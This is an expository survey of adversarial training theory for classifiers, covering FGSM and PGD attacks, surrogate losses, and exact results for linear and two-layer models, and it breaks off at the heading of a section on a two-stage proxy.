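# Surrogate and proxy models for analysing adversarial training dynamics

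## Adversarial training and what a proxy removes from it

Adversarial training (AT) is a method for making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. A neural network that classifies photographs accurately will often misclassify one after a change too slight for a person to notice, and anyone who can compute the network's gradients can easily find such a change. The altered input is called an adversarial example. At every update, AT searches for small changes to the training inputs that raise the current model's loss as much as possible, then trains the model on the altered inputs instead of the originals.

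Adversarial training is the standard defence against such attacks, but theorists understand little about how it behaves during training. Much of the theory concerns proxies, which are simpler models or procedures that researchers study in place of full adversarial training. The full procedure recomputes every perturbation against the current model at every step. Judging a proxy requires knowing what the full procedure does and which parts of it make the mathematics hard.

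### The objective and one step of training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote AT as a min-max problem, and most later work starts from their formula:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is an input with label $y$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $L$ is a loss such as cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the correct label). The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the perturbations $\delta$ that the adversary may use. For images it is usually the $\ell_\infty$ ball whose radius $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget, is the most that any pixel can change. Maximising over $\delta$ is the inner problem, which means attacking a fixed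 model, and minimising over $\theta$ is the outer problem, which means training the model against that attack.

A small value of $\rho$ would guarantee that no allowed perturbation fools the model, because even the worst one would leave the loss low. But this guarantee requires the true maximum of the loss over those perturbations, which neural network training never computes.

The cheapest approximation treats the loss as linear in the perturbation, so that $L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\delta^\top\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$. The best choice inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball then pushes every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))$. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it costs one gradient computation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the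 gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns any point that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. (The "descent" is on the negative loss; the attack climbs.)

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and seven PGD steps of size 2. One update goes like this:

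1. Draw a batch of images and shift each one by a random amount within the budget.
2. Hold $\theta$ fixed and take seven PGD steps on each image. Seven steps of size 2 could carry a pixel 14 units, so the projection does real work.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ at the perturbed images, treating the perturbations as constants.
4. Move $\theta$ a small distance against that gradient, and throw the perturbations away.

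When the same image comes round again, the search starts afresh, from a new random point and against a different model.

### Why the procedure resists analysis

For a neural network, the inner loss is not concave in $\delta$, so gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum that depends on where it started. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD as many as 100,000 times around a single image. The maxima they found lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another, but their loss values clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD solves the inner problem well enough, while allowing that isolated and much higher maxima might exist that gradient methods do not find. This should reassure practitioners more than analysts, because two perturbations with equal loss can still have different gradients with respect to $\theta$, and those gradients determine how the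 model's parameters change.

The training data also depend on the parameters. Ordinary theory studies gradient descent on a fixed set of examples, whereas in AT each update to $\theta$ changes the perturbations from which the next update learns. This feedback can cause problems even for a linear classifier. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, modelled AT as a game in which such a classifier and an adversary alternately play their best responses to each other. They proved that this alternating play may not converge, even though the game has a unique pure Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by leaving) at which the classifier is provably robust. In real AT the classifier takes a small gradient step instead of playing a full best response, so the result does not transfer directly,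 but it is a reason not to infer the path of training from the solution of the min-max problem. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, make the related criticism that AT runs a complete attack on the current model before each update, whereas standard methods for finite-dimensional min-max problems alternate between steps on the two sides.

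Then there is the gradient itself. The update treats the perturbation as a constant, although the perturbation depends on $\theta$. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, a classical result on differentiating a maximum. Write $g(\theta,\delta)=L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$ and $G(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}g(\theta,\delta)$. If $\mathcal{S}$ is compact and $\nabla_\theta g$ exists and is continuous, then $G$ has a derivative in every direction $h$, namely

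$$G'(\theta;h)=\sup_{\delta\in\delta^*(\theta)}h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of all exact maximisers. If there is only one, the formula reduces to $\nabla G(\theta)=\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$, and treating the perturbation as a constant is exactly right. In his lectures, Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, offers the theorem as a solution "under some conditions", and PGD on a network gives no assurance of meeting them. ReLU units and max-pooling make the loss non-smooth, PGD returns only approximate maximisers, and several perturbations may tie.

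Mądry and colleagues argued that these failures were harmless. The points where a ReLU network has no derivative form a set of measure zero, and a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region $\mathcal{S}'$, so the theorem applies to an adversary confined to $\mathcal{S}'$. They also stated as a corollary that the gradient at any maximiser, unique or not, yields a descent direction for the robust loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this corollary with a counterexample in which following the gradient at an optimal adversarial example increases the robust loss at any learning rate.

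A two-parameter example shows how this can happen. Suppose two perturbations have losses $u^\top\theta$ and $v^\top\theta$, up to a common constant, with $u=(2,1)$ and $v=(-1,1)$, so that they tie at $\theta=0$. An algorithm that finds only the first perturbation will step along $-u$. For $t>0$, the step $-tu$ lowers the first loss by $5t$ but raises the second by $t$, so the robust loss, which is the larger of the two, rises. A step along $(0,-1)$ would lower both losses.

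It is unclear how much such ties matter for real networks. Latorre and colleagues derived an alternative direction that raised robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10. They also report that plain PGD training does better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations across each batch), and that current theory cannot explain this.

### What each family of proxies simplifies

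Proxies avoid these obstacles by simplifying the adversary, the loss, the network, the data or the treatment of time, and most simplify more than one.

- Linear models keep the min-max objective but make the classifier so simple that the worst perturbation has a closed form.
- The two-stage proxy freezes the adversary: it trains a classifier on clean data, perturbs the data once against that classifier, and trains a second classifier on the result.
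- High-dimensional calculations assume random data of a simple kind and let the dimension grow until noisy training statistics settle onto a non-random curve, their deterministic equivalent.
- Small-perturbation expansions replace the worst-case loss with the first few terms of its series in $\epsilon$.
- Small-step approximations replace the sequence of discrete updates with an equation in continuous time.
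- Linearised networks replace a wide network with its first-order expansion in the parameters, so that a matrix of gradient inner products, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), governs training.
- Feature-learning models keep a nonlinear network but feed it toy data in which the theorist has planted the features.
- Linear transformers, which drop the softmax from the attention mechanism of a language model, make it possible to work out by hand what training on perturbed prompts does.

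Whether any of these proxies succeeds depends on which of three levels of agreement with full adversarial training is required. *Same final classifier* means that both end at the same decision rule, or at rules that approach each other in a stated limit, even if their training paths differ. *Same trajectory* means that they agree throughout training, either in their parameters or in a chosen statistic such as the test error at each step. *Same qualitative trend* means only that some quantity rises, falls or changes direction in both, though its size may differ.

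If a proxy agrees with adversarial training along the whole trajectory, through to the end of training, it also agrees on the final classifier. A proof that covers only a fixed stretch of time does not guarantee this. Agreement on the final classifier does not imply agreement earlier in training. Frank and Niles-Weed proved for binary classification that certain attacks are the strongest possible against *every* function that minimises the expected worst-case loss. A fixed attack can therefore be the right one for the finished model, which lends some support to freezing the adversary, but the theorem does not cover half-trained models.

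Two well-known failures of AT make good tests of a qualitative match. Both concern robust accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs that a stated attack has perturbed within the budget. *Robust overfitting* is a fall in robust test accuracy late in training while the training loss keeps falling. It typically starts soon after the first cut in the learning rate. *Catastrophic overfitting* occurs in single-step training, when a network trained against FGSM suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks such as PGD. Mądry and colleagues had already described the end state, but not its sudden onset. With a large budget, their FGSM-trained networks fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

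Some proxies exclude one of these failures by construction. If a model trains on unlimited data, its training loss and test loss coincide, so the usual form of robust overfitting cannot appear. A linear classifier cannot overfit catastrophically to FGSM in the $\ell_\infty$ ball, because FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation for a linear model. The absence of a failure in such a proxy is not evidence of what causes that failure in networks.

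### Full adversarial training is itself an approximation

Users of a classifier care about its worst-case error rate, the share of inputs that an adversary can make it misclassify. The error on any one input is either 0 or 1, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Full adversarial training therefore minimises a surrogate loss instead, usually cross-entropy. This surrogate loss is part of full adversarial training, whereas a proxy replaces the training process. PGD and the gradient formula introduce further approximations.

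Ordinary training can minimise a surrogate loss in place of the classification error because the surrogate is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it lowers the maximum possible error. In adversarial training, the adversary maximises the surrogate, and *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) points out that this can raise the bound while leaving the error at zero. The paper compares two perturbations in a problem with many classes. The first makes the model's probabilities almost uniform, with the correct class slightly ahead. The second gives the correct class a probability just under one half and a single wrong class just over one half. Only the second causes a misclassification, but with ten classes the cross-entropy is about 2.3 for the first and 0.7 for the second, so an adversary guided by cross-entropy picks the first.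 The paper argues that training against such an adversary guarantees nothing about worst-case error.

Their alternative gives the two players different objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \max_{j\ne y}\ \big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the surrogate loss and $f_\theta(x)_j$ is the model's score for class $j$. The attacker maximises the margin by which some wrong class beats the correct one. If the largest margin is positive, the attacker has an adversarial example; otherwise none exists within the budget. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, because an upper bound is the right objective to minimise. In practice the attack runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin,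 so ten classes require nine searches.

Robey and colleagues report that networks trained this way on CIFAR-10 do not show robust overfitting, which they attribute to the surrogate in the inner problem. I find the experiment suggestive, but I am less sure of their explanation.

The equivalence holds for an exact maximiser, but gradient ascent on a network is not guaranteed to find the maximum. The diagnosis also doesn't apply to problems with two classes, which include many theoretical proxies. With two classes, cross-entropy always falls as the correct class's margin grows, so the perturbation that maximises the loss also minimises the margin, and there is no misalignment. If a two-class proxy shows robust overfitting, something other than this misalignment must be causing it.

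Two-class problems keep a gap of their own, in the outer problem. Suppose that the adversary is perfect and that a sequence of functions drives the worst-case surrogate loss to its minimum. A loss is *adversarially consistent* if the worst-case error must then reach its minimum too. Write the loss as $\phi(f(x))$ for inputs with label $+1$ and $\phi(-f(x))$ for label $-1$, where $\phi$ is non-increasing. Frank and Niles-Weed settled which losses qualify in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023). As Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, restates the result, $\phi$ is adversarially consistent for every data distribution exactly when

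$$\inf_a \tfrac12\big(\phi(a)+\phi(-a)\big)<\phi(0).$$

No convex function satisfies this condition, because the average of a convex function at $a$ and $-a$ is never below its value at 0. This excludes the hinge loss and the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. A clipped loss such as $\min(1,\max(1-a/\rho,0))$ satisfies it.

In the standard counterexample for convex losses, both classes are distributed uniformly over the same ball of radius $\epsilon$. Let $f_n$ equal $1/n$ everywhere except at the centre, where it equals $-1/n$. The adversary can move any positive example to the centre and leave almost every negative example where it is, so the worst-case error is 100%, compared with 50% for a constant classifier. But as $n$ grows, every worst-case loss tends to $\phi(0)$, which is the minimum for these losses.

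Such distributions are not typical. When the data have a density, a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary training is also adversarially consistent for that distribution exactly when the classifier with the lowest worst-case error is unique, apart from changes that leave that error as it was. Frank's 2025 paper adds rates. Let $R^\epsilon$ be the worst-case error and $R^\epsilon_\phi$ the worst-case surrogate loss, with a star for the minimum over all functions, and let $\eta^*$ be the probability of label $+1$ at a point after an optimal attack on the data. If $\eta^*$ always stays at least $\alpha$ away from one half, then

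$$R^\epsilon(f)-R^\epsilon_*\ \le\ \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(\frac12-\alpha)}\,\big(R^\epsilon_\phi(f)-R^\epsilon_{\phi,*}\big),$$

where $C^*_\phi(\eta)=\inf_a[\eta\phi(a)+(1-\eta)\phi(-a)]$ and the denominator must be positive. For the logistic loss with $\alpha=1/4$ the factor comes to about 20, so the bound guarantees a robust error within one percentage point of the optimum only once the surrogate is within 0.0005 of its own. For convex losses the factor grows without limit as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero. If a worst-case error of zero is possible, as it is when the classes lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart, the factor drops to $1/\phi(0)$, or about 1.4 for the logistic loss.

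These bounds let $f$ range over all measurable functions and assume a perfect adversary. They limit the harm that the choice of loss can do, but do not determine what PGD achieves on a particular network. Frank leaves open whether the bounds can be improved. A further bound covers cases in which $\eta^*$ comes arbitrarily close to one half but the optimal classifier is still unique in the sense above. Frank works it out for two overlapping Gaussian classes of equal variance on a line. The optimal attack shifts each class by $\epsilon$ towards the other, and the bound weakens as $2\epsilon$ approaches the distance between the means. It fails when $2\epsilon$ equals that distance, because the attack can then make the two class distributions identical.

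## Exact results for linear models

A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. Its margin on an example with label $y=\pm1$ is $m=y\,w^\top x$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The inner maximisation has an exact solution for this model, so the min-max problem becomes an ordinary minimisation, and theorists can prove what training converges to and sometimes how fast.

### The worst perturbation in closed form

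A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w^\top\delta$. If the loss $\phi$ decreases as the margin grows, the adversary simply makes this change as negative as the budget allows. The dual norm $\|w\|_*=\max_{\|u\|\le1}w^\top u$ measures how far a perturbation of size one can move $w^\top x$, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(y\,w^\top(x+\delta)\big)=\phi\big(y\,w^\top x-\epsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

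The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and the worst $\ell_2$ perturbation is $-\epsilon y\,w/\|w\|_2$. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, and the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation is $-\epsilon y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$, which is the FGSM step. In regression with squared loss, the adversary moves the prediction $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ further from the target, so the loss becomes $(|y-w^\top x|+\epsilon\|w\|_*)^2$. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a version that covers both cases. For any convex, lower-semicontinuous loss, the adversary need only compare raising $w^\top x$ by $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ with lowering it by the same amount.

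Suppose a linear model has weights $w=(3,4)$, an example with label $+1$ has margin 2, and $\epsilon=0.1$. The $\ell_2$ norm of $w$ is 5 and its $\ell_1$ norm is 7. The $\ell_2$ adversary moves the input by $(-0.06,-0.08)$ and cuts the margin to 1.5. The $\ell_\infty$ adversary moves it by $(-0.1,-0.1)$ and cuts the margin to 1.3. The logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ rises from 0.127 to 0.201 under $\ell_2$ and to 0.241 under $\ell_\infty$.

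If $\phi$ is convex, the robust loss is also convex in $w$. Under $\ell_2$, the worst perturbation is unique whenever $w\neq0$, so Danskin's theorem applies and an update that holds the perturbation constant follows the true gradient. The exception is the origin, where the norm is not differentiable. In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019), the bound on the curvature of the robust loss contains a term proportional to $\epsilon/\|w\|$, so the proofs have to show that the weights stay away from zero.

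For a linear model, unlike most nonlinear ones, the worst perturbation depends on the label but not on $x$, so the adversary shifts every example in a class by the same vector.

### Soft thresholding for two Gaussian classes

Suppose the two labels are equally likely and $x$ given $y$ is Gaussian with mean $y\mu$ and identity covariance. The margin of a linear classifier is then Gaussian with mean $w^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\|w\|_2$. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary wins when the margin is below $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. Writing $\bar\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, the robust error is

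$$\bar\Phi\left(\frac{w^\top\mu-\epsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right).$$

The best $w$ maximises the fraction. Each weight should have the same sign as its mean, so coordinate $j$ contributes $|w_j|(|\mu_j|-\epsilon)$ to the numerator. If $|\mu_j|\le\epsilon$ that contribution is never positive, and the best weight is zero. On the remaining coordinates the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes $w_j$ proportional to what is left of the mean, which gives

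$$w_j=\mathrm{sgn}(\mu_j)\max(|\mu_j|-\epsilon,\,0).$$

Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding. The resulting robust error is $\bar\Phi(\|w\|_2)$.

No nonlinear classifier does better. Suppose the adversary ignores the classifier and shifts every example by $-yz$, where $z$ is $\mu$ with each coordinate clipped to $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]$. The class means become $\pm(\mu-z)=\pm w$, and no classifier can separate two such Gaussians with error below $\bar\Phi(\|w\|_2)$. Bhagoji (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, showed that linear classifiers are optimal for Gaussian data and norm-bounded adversaries. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate the result for any covariance $\Sigma$: the optimal weights are $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)$, where $z$ is the point in the ball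 of allowed perturbations closest to $\mu$ in the norm $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$. The attack in this argument is fixed in advance, as in the two-stage proxy, but it is computed from the true means instead of a clean classifier.

To see how much thresholding can matter, suppose one coordinate has mean 2, 400 others have mean 0.1, and $\epsilon=0.2$. The best clean classifier uses $w=\mu$ and misclassifies 0.23% of clean inputs, but its robust error is about 56%, worse than guessing, because the adversary can reverse all 400 weak coordinates at once. Soft thresholding keeps only the strong coordinate, which raises the clean error to 2.3% but lowers the robust error to 3.6%.

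Dan and colleagues give an example of two problems with the same clean difficulty but very different robust difficulty. Both have means of length 6, so the best clean error is about one in a billion for each. The first mean is spread evenly over $d$ coordinates, and the second is concentrated in a single coordinate. With $\epsilon=6/\sqrt d$, the adversary can erase the first mean completely, so no classifier does better than chance. For the second, the best robust error approaches the best clean error as $d$ grows.

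Adversarial training minimises a surrogate loss, but in this model its target is still this optimum. For a fixed $\|w\|_2$, the attacked margin has a fixed variance, so any decreasing loss has its lowest expected value where the mean of that margin is largest, which is in the direction of the soft-thresholded $\mu$. The general failure of convex losses that Frank and Niles-Weed proved therefore does not affect this model. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) identify wider conditions under which convex surrogates and the robust error share their optimal linear classifiers. These results assume unlimited data. When the sample size is only proportional to the dimension, the trained weights deviate from the formula, and tracking them requires high-dimensional calculations.

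Whether robustness changes the optimal classifier depends on the attack norm and, under $\ell_2$, on class balance. Under $\ell_2$ the closest point $z$ lies along $\mu$, so the robust and clean optima coincide for balanced classes. Dobriban and colleagues show that they differ when the classes are imbalanced. If $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the class proportions, the clean rule compares $x^\top\mu/\|\mu\|_2$ with the threshold $\ln(\pi_-/\pi_+)/(2\|\mu\|_2)$, while the robust rule replaces $\|\mu\|_2$ in that threshold by $\|\mu\|_2-\epsilon$. With $\|\mu\|_2=1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the robust threshold is twice as far from zero as the clean one, in the direction of the rarer class.

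With three Gaussian classes in a row, the optimal region for the middle class is either empty or at least $2\epsilon$ wide, because an adversary could push every point out of a narrower one. A small change in the class proportions can therefore make the optimal thresholds jump, which cannot happen in two-class proxies.

### Gradient training on separable data

The Gaussian results describe a final classifier, but for linearly separable data there are also theorems about the path of training. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) studies full-batch gradient descent from zero weights, with an exact attack and the exponential loss $e^{-m}$. Among hyperplanes through the origin that classify every training example correctly, let $\gamma_q$ be the largest possible $\ell_q$ distance to the nearest example, and let $\ell_p$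 be the dual norm of $\ell_q$.

With this loss the adversary's effect comes out as a common factor. If $L_0$ is the clean training loss and $L_\epsilon$ the robust one, then

$$L_\epsilon(w)=e^{\epsilon\|w\|_p}L_0(w),\qquad \ln L_\epsilon(w)=\ln L_0(w)+\epsilon\|w\|_p.$$

Minimising the robust loss thus means minimising a norm penalty plus the logarithm of the clean loss. When $\epsilon>\gamma_q$, the adversary can make the data inseparable, and the robust loss has a unique finite minimiser. When $\epsilon<\gamma_q$, the data stay separable under attack. The loss can then approach zero but never reach it, and the weights grow without limit while their direction converges.

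| Training | Limiting direction | Error in direction after $T$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clean gradient descent | largest $\ell_2$ margin | order $1/\ln T$ |
| $\ell_2$ AT, $\epsilon$ tied to $T$ | largest $\ell_2$ margin | order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithms |
| $\ell_q$ AT, fixed $\epsilon<\gamma_q$ | largest $\ell_2$ margin that survives the worst $\ell_q$ attack | order $\ln n/\ln T$ |

Here $n$ is the number of examples, and the theorems assume inputs of length at most one and small enough steps. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, adversarial training reaches the same classifier as clean training, so the attack affects only the speed of training. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the classifier it reaches shifts from the ordinary maximum-margin classifier towards the one with the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin as $\epsilon$ rises to $\gamma_\infty$.

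Adversarial training converges faster because its gradient decays more slowly as the weights grow. In clean training, the loss shrinks roughly like $e^{-\gamma_2\|w\|}$ and the gradient shrinks with it, so the norm can grow only like $\ln t/\gamma_2$. The adversary replaces $\gamma_2$ with $\gamma_2-\epsilon$ in the exponent, which lets the norm grow faster. Li and colleagues prove that the part of $w$ orthogonal to the limiting direction stays bounded, so faster growth in the norm means faster convergence in direction.

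But this argument also shows that the $1/\sqrt T$ rate depends heavily on the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. With a fixed $\epsilon$, the norm still grows only logarithmically, and the gain is roughly a constant factor $\gamma_2/(\gamma_2-\epsilon)$. To get the faster rate, the theorem sets $\gamma_2-\epsilon$ to about $1/\sqrt T$, which requires knowing the margin of the data and the length of training in advance, and budgets aren't chosen this way in practice. The number of steps also grows like $n^{1+1/a}$, where $a$ depends on the geometry of the examples closest to the boundary and can be small.

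Li and colleagues trained a one-hidden-layer network on two handwritten digits and found that adversarial training reduced the clean training loss faster than clean training did. The advantage shrank as the network widened. They attribute this to wider networks separating the hidden representations by a larger margin, which makes the same perturbation budget relatively weaker.

Charles and colleagues ask a more practical question, how long training takes to reach a geometric margin of $\epsilon$, meaning that no training example lies within $\epsilon$ of the boundary. They use the logistic loss and $\ell_2$ attacks with $\epsilon<\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the largest achievable margin. The core of the proof is visible in a simpler algorithm, a perceptron that updates only on examples the adversary can flip. Each update raises the component of $w$ along the best separator by at least $\gamma-\epsilon$,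 while $\|w\|^2$ rises by at most $(1+\epsilon)^2$. After $T$ updates, then, $T(\gamma-\epsilon)\le\|w\|\le\sqrt T(1+\epsilon)$, so

$$T\le\left(\frac{1+\epsilon}{\gamma-\epsilon}\right)^2.$$

With $\gamma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$ the algorithm stops within nine updates. For logistic regression the robust loss falls at a rate of order $(\ln t)^2/t$. Once it is below $\ln 2/n$, every example's loss is below $\ln 2$, the value at a margin of zero, so every example is classified correctly under attack. This happens after a number of steps polynomial in $n$ and $1/(\gamma-\epsilon)$. Stochastic gradient descent has a similar guarantee for its averaged weights.

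Clean gradient descent can take exponentially long to reach a large margin. Suppose the only training example is $x=(1,0)$ with $y=1$, and the initial weights are $(0,c)$. The clean gradient points along $x$, so the second weight stays at $c$ and the first must outgrow it, but the first grows only like $\ln t$. Adversarial training adds the term $-\epsilon w/\|w\|$, which shrinks the second weight directly. With $c=10$, a target margin of $\epsilon=0.9$ and step size 1, clean training needs about 900 million steps and adversarial training needs 13. Charles and colleagues state a larger lower bound for clean training, $\exp(c/(1-\epsilon))$ steps, which appears to be an error. The logarithmic growth of the first weight gives about $\exp(c\,\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2})$ steps. This is still exponential in $c$, though the example depends on a bad starting point.

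Training on adversarial examples is also not enough by itself to produce this speed. Suppose that in each round a solver returns an arbitrary separator of the clean data and all adversarial examples generated so far. Charles and colleagues construct a two-point dataset on which the solver can keep returning small-margin classifiers for a number of rounds exponential in the dimension. Similarly, Balcan and colleagues' alternating best responses could fail to converge because fitting the current attack perfectly leaves too much freedom in the choice of classifier. Taking small gradient steps on the convex robust loss removes that freedom.

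### Penalties in regression

For the exponential loss, adversarial training was a penalised problem with a constant penalty. Squared loss gives something subtler. Expanding the robust loss over $n$ examples with residuals $r_i=y_i-w^\top x_i$ gives

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\epsilon\|w\|_*\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|+\epsilon^2\|w\|_*^2.$$

Ridge regression penalises $\|w\|_2^2$ and the lasso penalises $\|w\|_1$, each with a fixed strength. The middle term here penalises the dual norm with a strength proportional to the average error, so the penalty weakens as the fit improves.

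Adversarial training of a linear regression model is equivalent to penalised regression when the mean absolute residual does not depend on the weights $w$. Ribeiro and colleagues assume centred inputs, non-negative targets, and a solution small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. All residuals are then non-negative, and because the inputs average to zero, the mean residual equals the mean target whatever $w$ is. The penalty therefore depends only on $\|w\|_*$, and every solution of $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training is also a lasso solution for some penalty strength. By the same reasoning, $\ell_2$ training matches ridge regression. Outside these conditions, the match is approximate when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten predictors, the coefficients from $\ell_\infty$ training were almost indistinguishable from the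 lasso's across the whole range of penalties.

Adversarial training differs from ridge regression and the lasso when the model has more parameters than examples and can fit the data exactly. Ridge regression and the lasso approach the exact fit of smallest norm only as their penalty tends to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training returns that fit for every budget up to a positive threshold, which can be computed from the data. A single example with $y=1$ and $\|x\|_2=1$ shows why. For weights $w=ax$ and budget $\epsilon$, the square root of the robust loss is $|1-a|+\epsilon|a|$. Its minimum is at $a=1$, an exact fit, for any $\epsilon<1$ and at $a=0$ for any $\epsilon>1$. Ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ gives $a=1/(1+\lambda)$, which changes smoothly with $\lambda$. With more examples there is usually a range of intermediate solutions, but the change to an exact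 fit is still abrupt. Below the threshold, raising the budget does not change the trained model, even if the targets are noisy.

The changing penalty allows the adversarial budget to be set without knowing the noise level. Standard guarantees for the lasso require a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, which is usually unknown. In adversarial training, the penalty already scales with the noise through the average residual. With $p$ input coordinates bounded by $M$ and Gaussian noise, a budget of order $M\sqrt{\ln p/n}$ achieves the same bound on prediction error as the lasso at any noise level.

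### Two-layer networks and the reflected loss

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora) extends the separable-data argument to a nonlinear model. The network is $f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\sigma(w_r^\top x)$, where $\sigma(z)=\max(sz,z)$ is a leaky ReLU with slope $s$ for negative inputs. Stochastic gradient descent trains the weights $w_r$, while the output weights $a_r=\pm\kappa$ stay fixed. The data still have a linear separator with margin $\gamma$, and the adversary has an $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon<\gamma$.

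The inner problem no longer has a closed form, so the proof must show that PGD solves it. To make this possible, the attack maximises a reflected loss. If $\ell(z)=\ln(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic loss at margin $z$, the reflected loss is

$$\ell_-(z)=-\ell(-z)=-\ln(1+e^{z}),$$

which is concave in $z$ and lies below the 0-to-1 error, whereas $\ell$ is convex. The outer problem keeps the ordinary logistic loss. With two classes, an exact adversary would choose the same perturbation under either loss. What changes is the gradient. At a margin of 5 the slope of the logistic loss is about 0.007 in size, and gradient ascent barely moves. The reflected loss has a slope of about 0.993 there, and flattens only after the attack has succeeded.

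Experiments on the digits 0 and 1 fit this account. Against a network trained on clean data, reflecting the loss raised the error under an $\ell_\infty$ PGD attack from 3.3% to 28.6%, and under an $\ell_2$ PGD attack from 0.3% to 25.6%. It made no difference to FGSM, because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size. On CIFAR-10 with a deep residual network, training with either loss gave nearly the same robust accuracy, 48.9% and 48.8%, with 16 attack steps and a budget of 8.

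The convergence theorem holds for any network width and any bounded initialisation. With $\kappa=1/\sqrt m$ and inputs of length at most $R$, some iterate reaches an expected error of order $\tau$ within roughly $(R+\epsilon)^2/\big((\gamma-\epsilon)^2s^2\tau^2\big)$ training steps, provided PGD runs long enough at each step. When $s=1$, the network is linear and the theorem bounds the true robust error. For a nonlinear network, the bounded error includes only attacks that push the score below $-\beta$, where the score is computed with the hidden weights scaled to unit norm and $\beta\ge2\epsilon(1-s)\kappa\sqrt m$.

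This condition is more restrictive than it looks. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change the normalised score by at most $\epsilon\kappa\sqrt m$. If $s<\tfrac12$, as it is for the usual leaky ReLU, the required $\beta$ is larger than this maximum, so an attack counts only if the network had already misclassified the clean input. The theorem then limits how often the network gives a clean input a score below $-\beta$, but it does not guarantee that correctly classified inputs withstand an attack. Mianjy and Arora show that shrinking $\kappa$ can make $\beta$ as small as desired, but the scores shrink in proportion, so the restriction remains. A lemma used to prove the theorem is more informative. It bounds the trained network's error against any given attack that respects the budget, though it does not rule out that a stronger attack would succeed.

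The proof of that lemma again uses the perceptron argument, with every hidden unit drifting towards or away from the one direction that separates the data. The network is nonlinear, but a linear function is enough to solve the problem.

Image classifiers lack both properties that these proofs rely on, because their inner problem is not concave and the worst perturbation differs between inputs. Image classifiers also learn their features. An adversarially trained linear model can discard a fragile coordinate, as soft thresholding does, but it cannot learn a more robust one. The analysis by Ribeiro and colleagues still applies when inputs first pass through a fixed linear map $S$, because the penalty becomes $\epsilon\|S^\top w\|_*$. In a deep network, the map is nonlinear and changes at every update, so the feature changes that a fixed pixel budget allows also vary during training.

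## Freezing the adversary: the two-stage proxy

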